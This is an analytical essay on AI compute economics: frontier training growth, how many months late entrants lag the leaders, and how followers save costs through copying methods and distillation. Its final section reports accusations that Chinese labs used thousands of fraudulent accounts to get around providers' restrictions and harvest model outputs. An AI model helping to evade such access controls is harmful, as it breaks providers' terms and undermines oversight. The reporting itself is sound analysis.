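If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 29 times larger in 2.1 years. A site sized for today's largest training run that opened then would have about a thirtieth of the compute needed to match the frontier. Grok 4 used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. On the same trend, a frontier run two years later would need the equivalent of 2.5 million, more than any single data center has today.

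Nobody outside the companies can confirm that training runs have kept to that trend since early 2025, so a more cautious measure is the record for computing capacity at a single site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it grows 12-fold in 2.1 years, and the entrant's site would still be far too small.

The new site would, however, be less than 2.1 years behind in capability, because its owner could use the methods available on opening day. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the leaders' compute multiplied by efficiency grows 15-fold a year. At that rate they gain a factor of 29 in about 15 months, so the new site would open that far behind the frontier, or 13 months behind on the more cautious measure. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the 15-month gap would fall to about ten months.

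To match the leaders when its data center opens, the entrant would have to build for a frontier 12 to 29 times as large as today's, and commit the money before knowing whether the trend will last. The leaders are taking the same risk, including Meta with its Hyperion site. The entrant could avoid the wait by renting chips, but it would pay the current market price.

### Does a growing gap in compute matter?

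A developer on a flat budget has a smaller share of the leaders' compute every year. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether its models must also fall further behind depends on how one measures performance.

Fogelson and colleagues, using slightly different growth rates from those above, imagine two developers that start level. Both benefit from the better chips and methods that everybody shares, but one keeps its budget flat while the other multiplies its spending every year. The developer on a flat budget advances at 55 percent of the frontier's speed, almost the same as the earlier result.

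A measure of performance is "meek" if the gap between these two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, is meek because both developers keep getting closer to the same limit. The leader gets near it first and then has hardly any room left to improve.

For measures without a limit, the condition is much stricter. If the two developers' compute grows as x^t and y^t, the logarithms are t × log(x) and t × log(y), whose ratio stays constant. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a constant difference, so a score that rose with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute would keep the two developers a fixed distance apart. Provided that performance grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than such a score.

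The same skill can often be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Time horizons have no upper limit, but the success rate on tasks of any fixed length cannot exceed 100%.

Fogelson and colleagues compare the two measures in a stylized example that starts from GPT-4 and doubles the frontier's time horizon every seven months. The leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls to about 3 points after ten. By then, the leader's time horizon is about 200 times the follower's. Someone who only needs one-hour tasks done would hardly notice the difference between the two developers, but it would be very important to someone who wanted to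 hand over a year's work. Horizons have actually been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, so both effects should arrive sooner.

Chess is an example of convergence. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps against other chess programs.

Fogelson and colleagues expect some AI capabilities to spread widely and others to stay with the few developers that can keep increasing their spending. If so, restricting a rival's access to chips would only delay the rival in capabilities where performance has a limit, but could hold it back permanently in the others.

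The performance that late entrants care about shows no sign of a ceiling. Individual benchmarks have a maximum score, but the Epoch Capabilities Index does not. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 points on the index in September 2026, 16 more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier. If a developer on a flat budget advanced at 55 percent of the frontier's speed, it would gain about 8 points a year while the leaders gained 14, and so fall another 6 points behind every year.

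Narrower uses do reach a point where better performance adds little. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and that further progress has been of little use. In such cases the performance effect ends while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. A company that wants a model for one such task loses little by waiting.

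Even an upper limit on scores may not help an entrant that has to compete directly with the leaders. The gap on a bounded measure usually widens before it narrows, and the entrant could run out of money while it waits. Small differences can also be worth a lot where only relative position counts. In automated trading, for example, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. The two developers in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* would have almost equal scores in the long run, but customers who always want the best model would still choose the one with more compute.

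## How far behind are the late entrants, and what have they spent?

How much a follower spends depends heavily on how far behind it is. Under the previous section's formulas, which account for rising frontier budgets, cheaper chips and better methods, a developer seven months behind the leaders pays about a fifth of what they pay, and one twelve months behind pays a sixteenth. Published estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 cover an even wider range. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

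### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. For each day since 2023, it measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. The lag averaged seven months up to December 2025. It never fell below four months, and it reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

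Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a week old, was about eight months behind. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and fitted a statistical model much like the ECI's. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day before it, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

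In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The range covers two kinds of test. On 70 tests of narrow skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). On simulated networks, which a model has to attack in many steps, GLM-5.2 only equaled Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

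| Source | Followers | What it measured | Date or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | May 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | Open-weight models | Cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
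| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 look inconsistent at first. Open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much, but the reported lag is four months.

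Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for when a follower has caught up. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The rest of the difference is probably due to uneven progress at the frontier. The top score rose 11 points in the six and a half months between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 21 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 8 points opens in less than five months.

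The three-month average lag for open-weight models up to October 2025 also seems inconsistent with the seven-month lag for Chinese models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Meta's open-weight models partly explain the difference. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, a month after the first closed model to outscore it, when Chinese developers were much further behind.

A lag also grows every day until the follower's next release. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the first American model to outscore it was 4.4 months old. By September 1, no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 on the index, so the lag had grown to almost six months. Commentators tend to calculate the lag on launch day, when it is smallest.

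The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scaling01 found Kimi K3 less than two months behind. Coding problems and agent tasks, most of them short, make up 58 percent of that index, and Kimi K3 is very good at them. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat every American model in a test of building web pages and had "all but erased" the American lead. In mathematics it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. It also did badly in a joint cybersecurity test by CAISI and its British counterpart, reaching step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Flanders-China quotes, wrote that China "has caught up in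 frontier AI", which these results support for web design but not for breaking into networks.

Tuning to benchmarks can hide several months of lag. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that developers could not have trained on. On one of these, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. On a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46 and 63 percent. But V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in the three public mathematics contests. CAISI is hardly neutral, since the department it belongs to also enforces the export controls on China. But the ECI shows nearly the same lag, since the first model to outscore V4 Pro on it was GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old.

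Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would score about 161 points. No generally available model reached that level until late April 2026, and Anthropic's staff were already using a version of Mythos Preview two months before then. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which might add a month to the true gap.

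Some widely quoted figures are percentages, which can't be converted into months. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's gap with the US at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 2.7 percent, based on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

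The size of these percentage gaps depends on where each scale starts, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the models are nearly equal. Kimi K3 was 3 percent below the best model on the ECI when it was more than four months behind. If Epoch AI had set its scale 100 points higher, the same gap would have been 2 percent. The user-vote gap is easier to interpret. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. Under the Elo formula, which such leaderboards borrow from chess, users would then prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. That difference matters little for everyday questions, on which users can barely tell good models apart, but it doesn't measure how the models compare on programming work that takes a week.

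The evidence best fits a lag of about six months in general capability in the second half of 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also guessed six months for that model, with a minimum of four. Estimates based on other sets of tests range from under two months to eight, and they can all be right because each set weights skills differently.

### What four entrants got for their money

The next table follows four late entrants on the ECI, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026. The lag is measured from the release of the first model that scored higher. An error of a point or two in a score can change the lag by months, so the pattern across several releases is more reliable than any one row.

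| Developer | Model | Released | ECI | Lag in months | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 2.8 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133 | 6.8 | 12 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 153 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155 | 5.9 | 7 |
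| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 140 | 1.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149 | 8.5 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (update) | August 2026 | 155 | 6.2 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 141 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 | 4.4 | 5 |

**xAI** got close to the frontier faster than any of the others, and it did so by using a lot of computing power. Elon Musk started the company in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 scored within a point of the best model on sale. Epoch AI estimates that training its predecessor, Grok 3, took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost between $0.4 billion and $2 billion at the rental rates that Denain and Wu assume. DeepSeek's R1, released four weeks before Grok 3, got about the same score with one ninetieth of the training compute. But R1 is a reasoning model, and Epoch AI scored a version of Grok 3 without reasoning, so the comparison favors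 R1. Grok 3 was the best model without reasoning at the time.

The company did not hold that position, although it went on to build the world's largest data center. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on national AI programs, reports that Colossus 2 has about 550,000 current-generation chips and a stated path to a million. The paper puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so Colossus 2 would have cost roughly $17 billion to $28 billion. Yet the Grok models went from three months behind in February 2026 to more than six months behind that summer. SpaceXAI now makes money from its early construction by renting capacity to Anthropic, one of the companies it set out to catch.

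**Meta** was only a month behind in the summer of 2024, but its Llama 4 trailed the best model by 12 points in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The first result, Muse Spark, did not arrive until April 2026 and halved the gap to 6 points. The gap has not shrunk since, and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7 points behind in August. In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far, and claimed the best results yet on agent tasks. Muse Wonder, though not the Full version, scored 44 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's spending on about a million H100-equivalents and some of the industry's most expensive researchers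 has so far returned it to the group of close followers.

**DeepSeek** is the usual example of catching up cheaply. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in 2023. The December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

That figure is believable. Epoch AI puts V3's training compute at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $4 million to $19 million by Denain and Wu's formula. But DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the chips' purchase price. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, almost 300 times the V3 figure. This is an outsider's guess, and the fund used some of those servers for its own business.

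DeepSeek's $5.6 million was the cost of a single training run, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total. The ratio between individual runs is much smaller. R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times that. At the same rental rates, R1 would have cost $5 million to $22 million and o1 $50 million to $220 million. A tenfold saving is still remarkable for a company one month behind, since the formulas in the previous section would predict a saving of about a fifth.

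DeepSeek has not come as close to the leaders since R1. That model appeared when reasoning models were four months old, and the leaders had probably not yet put much compute into that kind of training. As they did, DeepSeek fell back to seven and a half months behind in December 2025 and eight and a half the following April, before an update in August cut the gap to about six. DeepSeek is also no longer a cheap operation, as it has raised billions in funding, according to Axios. Its remaining advantage is price. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks.

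**Moonshot**, founded in Beijing in 2023, has the steadiest record. Its five main releases from July 2025 to July 2026 lagged the frontier by 6.8, 6.7, 5.7, 5.0 and 4.4 months. The improvement is less clear in points, where the gaps were 7, 4, 7, 8 and 5. The lag in months therefore shrank mostly because the frontier was advancing faster.

Moonshot's known training runs are tiny by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $7 million to $33 million at the same rates. That was nearly twice the compute of Kimi K2 six and a half months earlier, a growth rate of about 3.4-fold a year. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and must have cost considerably more. Some of the saving came from learning from stronger models, and thezvi judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled".

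By August 2026, the late entrants' scores differed little despite their differences in spending. SpaceXAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released models that month that scored between 155 and 156.5 points, about six months behind the frontier. One of these companies owned the largest data center in the world, and another had been buying whatever chips the export controls allowed. Any competent developer with moderate funds seems able to get within about six months of the frontier, but having several times as many chips has not been enough to get closer.

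A company that starts late can still take the lead. Anthropic started in 2021, more than five years after OpenAI, and its Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the index in June 2026. Anthropic spent heavily too, but it had been close to the front since early 2024, so it never had to make up a long lag.

### Governments that start now

Governments that want their own frontier AI would start much further back than these companies did. The European Union is a useful example because it has money, researchers and an established developer. The news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an earlier version of the plan with four or five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 processors.

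Split evenly across seven gigafactory sites, €30 billion is €4.3 billion each, about the cost of 100,000 chips. Even at $1.20 to the euro, the whole program would cost $36 billion, slightly less than one typical one-gigawatt data center. Anthropic's spending on compute reached that much a year in the third quarter of 2026. With 100,000 chips at each site, Europe would have about 700,000 in total, not many more than Colossus 2 already has at one site. American companies will have built much larger sites by the time the gigafactories open.

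The plan is therefore far too small to catch up with the leaders, but it provides plenty of compute for following them closely. Even with nothing better than H100s running at 30 percent of their peak, one gigafactory could repeat all of R1's training in a day and a half, and Kimi K2.5's in a little over two days. Experiments would take several times as long, and many companies and laboratories would share the machines, but a site of this size could support a developer like Moonshot.

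Chips for the final run are therefore unlikely to be holding Europe back now. Its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026 with a score of 142.5. OpenAI's o1 had reached that level 16 months earlier, and Chinese developers had passed it with runs that a gigafactory could finish in days. Woodward and Rogoyski give two other explanations. The more convincing one is that the leading laboratories have built up know-how "which money alone does not buy." The other is electricity, which costs European industry about twice what it costs in the United States. Power accounts for only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a large American data center, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 7 percent.

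*Sovereign by necessity?* is mainly about why governments want to try despite all this. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this demonstrated a risk of depending on foreign AI that had until then been theoretical, particularly for countries that will need such models to defend their networks.

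They nevertheless conclude that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It still depends on American chips, and it accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion on similar terms. About 70 percent of the national projects counted in one index have a foreign partner, usually American.

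For countries with little existing capability, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a much cheaper approach, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A government would run open-weight or licensed models on computers it controls, adapt them to its own languages, and train people to test and operate them. This protects it from being cut off, but the models it uses would be some months old. The approach also depends on others continuing to publish good open-weight models, and China could restrict its developers' releases as the United States restricted Anthropic's.

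Their paper gives little attention to the middle option of training national models that stay six months to a year behind the frontier. They grant that a determined state "can always build last year's model" and estimate that by 2026 it would cost less than $10 million to copy a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. That estimate is too cautious, since DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 for about that much in 2024.

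The running costs are a better argument against this middle course. In roughly the year to mid-2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. If that spending has since grown 3.5-fold a year, like the cost of frontier training, it would now be between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion a year for each company. Europe's gigafactory budget could cover that for a decade or more at today's level, but for only two or three years if spending keeps growing at the same rate.

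## How much can a late entrant save by learning from the leaders?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. The best Chinese models are only about six months behind the leaders, whereas a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 20 months behind if capability depended on compute alone.

Better chips and methods explain part of the difference, because every developer gets them sooner or later. At the growth rates used earlier, with efficiency improving threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about ten months behind. Staying within six months should take about a quarter of the leader's budget, so a follower that does it with a tenth must be cutting its costs by a further factor of 2.5 in some other way. This estimate is rough, since Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make some of the best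 Chinese models, don't publish accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai also had only a tenth of the leader's budget between them, so each must have made a larger saving.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether a follower could make up for a tenfold gap in compute by having better ideas than the leaders, copying their methods, or training on the output of their models. Each of these helps the follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than it benefits the leaders. If both sides become twice as efficient, the leaders still have ten times as much compute as the follower.

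### Better ideas

A developer short of chips has a strong reason to economize, and DeepSeek has done so inventively. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. Its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the group's average, so DeepSeek does not have to train a second model as a judge. A follower can also take more risks with untested designs, because a failed run costs it far less than it would cost a leader.

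In November 2026, Z.ai claimed that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if that is right, a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute to train.

The leaders also have advantages in research. Most research compute goes to experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas, and do so at the scale where it will use them. Some of the best ideas, like the Transformer, also save more at larger scale. The leaders also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China.

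The record so far favors the companies with the most compute. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with compute. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese developers are probably slightly, but not substantially, more efficient because they have to be. A follower may well have the best idea in a given year, but it would need a lasting advantage to make up the missing factor of 2.5, and there is little reason to expect it to have better ideas than the leaders year after year.

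### Copying methods

Followers can often work out a method from very little information once they know it works. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict proteins' three-dimensional shapes far better than earlier programs, but it described the design only in outline. About seven months later, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) presented a similar program, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. DeepMind published its full method the same day, so the RoseTTAFold team had worked without AlphaFold 2's detailed architecture or training recipe.

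RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not equal it. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90 percent, according to Epoch AI's reading of the published charts. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute, so some of the difference may be due to its smaller training run rather than to gaps in its developers' knowledge.

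Reasoning models spread faster. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. DeepSeek published both its method and R1's parameters in January 2025, and others soon improved on its work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these efforts, lists results on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. DeepSeek had trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to score 47 percent using reinforcement learning alone. The same model scored 60 percent when trained with a later method called VAPO.

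The leaders can learn from these sources too. They read the academic literature and can download and study open-weight models. OpenAI loses researchers to Mistral but also hires them from universities. Data also flows both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling.

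A follower that copies the leaders still has to find out which details matter and then start a new training run, while the leaders keep improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on experiments and other research compute as on final runs, which they would hardly do if they could look up the answers. Epoch AI also cites an economic study which found that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but an effect of that size gives no reason to expect a tenfold saving.

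Copying is still essential to a follower, which would otherwise have to discover all of the leaders' latest methods itself. But the estimate of a ten-month lag already assumed that the follower could use those methods, so copying can't also explain why the lag is only six months rather than ten.

### How distillation works

That leaves distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Suppose the teacher gives "river" 60 percent, "stream" 30 percent and "lake" 10 percent. An ordinary text contains only one of these words, but the student finds out how plausible all three were. Training adjusts the student to minimize

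−Σ q(w) × log p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words.

Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so rivals have to use the model's written answers instead. Strictly speaking, this is training on synthetic data, but most people now call it distillation. The developer collects answers to a large set of questions, preferably with the reasoning written out, throws away the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

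Distillation usually happens after pre-training and before large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. Distilled examples can help it succeed sometimes.

The distillation step takes very little compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides its cost into running the teacher and training the student. By the usual rule of thumb,

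compute ≈ 2 × T × D + 6 × S × D

where T and S are the numbers of parameters that the teacher and student use at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the data. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took about 4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so the formula gives about 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of what it took to train R1. But somebody had already paid to pre-train the student, which costs far more than the distillation.

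### From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen

DeepSeek did this experiment itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model, includes results for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples. The table gives their scores on AIME; on MATH, a set of somewhat easier competition problems; and on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
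|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student model has 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion and uses only some of them at a time. The student scored 73 percent on AIME, compared with 47 percent for the same Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek found that, for a model of this size, copying a stronger model was cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning.

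The amount of compute that distillation seems to save depends on the test. Epoch AI compared the distilled models' compute with what ordinary pre-training would have needed to reach the same scores. The saving was severalfold on GPQA but at least a hundredfold on MATH.

MATH makes small models look more capable than they are. The teacher scores 97 percent, which limits how large its measured lead can be. The two smallest students were built from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics. Competition problems also depend mostly on a method, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking each one, that a model can learn from relatively few examples.

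Knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology takes up more of a model's capacity, and a few billion tokens of worked answers can't supply much of it. GPQA tests this knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing gets 25 percent. The smallest student scored 9 points above that, compared with 46 for R1. A company that only wants a model for mathematics could therefore save a great deal by distilling, but it may not be able to match a frontier model's whole range of abilities as cheaply.

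### A severalfold saving, on thin evidence

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs for broad capability by a factor of several, though probably not ten. That would cover the missing factor of 2.5. The estimate is based on a few loosely comparable cases.

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers changed other things besides adding distilled data, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling facts.

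The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, have published direct measurements of compute. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters took 8 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Two conventionally trained models of about that size took two and seven times as much, and their performance was broadly similar in many languages. All these models are tiny by frontier standards. The developers also owned the teacher model, and a company that can only buy a rival's answers might save less.

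A follower saves money as well as compute. Lambert points out that companies that can't get enough chips can buy a rival's output instead, in effect paying for someone else's compute. Lambert estimates from Anthropic's figures that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. At $25 per million, those tokens would cost $4 million to $10 million. By comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year. American developers pay human experts to write much of their equivalent material. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, the companies that organize this work earn billions of dollars.

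The same essay argues that people overrate distillation, because most of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. A developer can start that without a teacher model if it has to. DeepSeek did so with R1-Zero, which it trained without any example answers. R1-Zero scored 71 percent on AIME and 96 percent on MATH, 9 points and 1 point below R1. This evidence is weaker if the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, was trained on a rival's output, as the US government contends.

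In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that distillation's contribution is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning, but that it remains most useful when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers on open projects have struggled to use the newest models as teachers.

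These objections lower the estimate but don't rule it out. A factor of 2.5 is a modest saving, and it could come partly from distilled data and partly from the follower's own engineering.

### The accusations

Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models without permission. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.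 Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

Judging by these numbers, the companies seem to have depended on distillation to very different degrees. Lambert thinks the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could have meaningfully improved their models, but that DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth as many as the examples it used to distill R1 into Qwen. Anthropic may not have found all the exchanges. It also has an interest in the argument, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls, which it says distillation undermines.

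In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. Alibaba had not responded when China's state-owned Global Times reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some of them pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

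A White House official accused Kimi of covertly learning from Anthropic. In reply, Randy Xia, an employee of Kimi's developer Moonshot, joked that the company deserved a Guinness World Record for building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had come out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15 (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Fable 5 already topped Epoch AI's index in June, so Xia's count is probably too short. But even six weeks is very little time to collect data and train on it, and Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have learned a lot from older Claude models.

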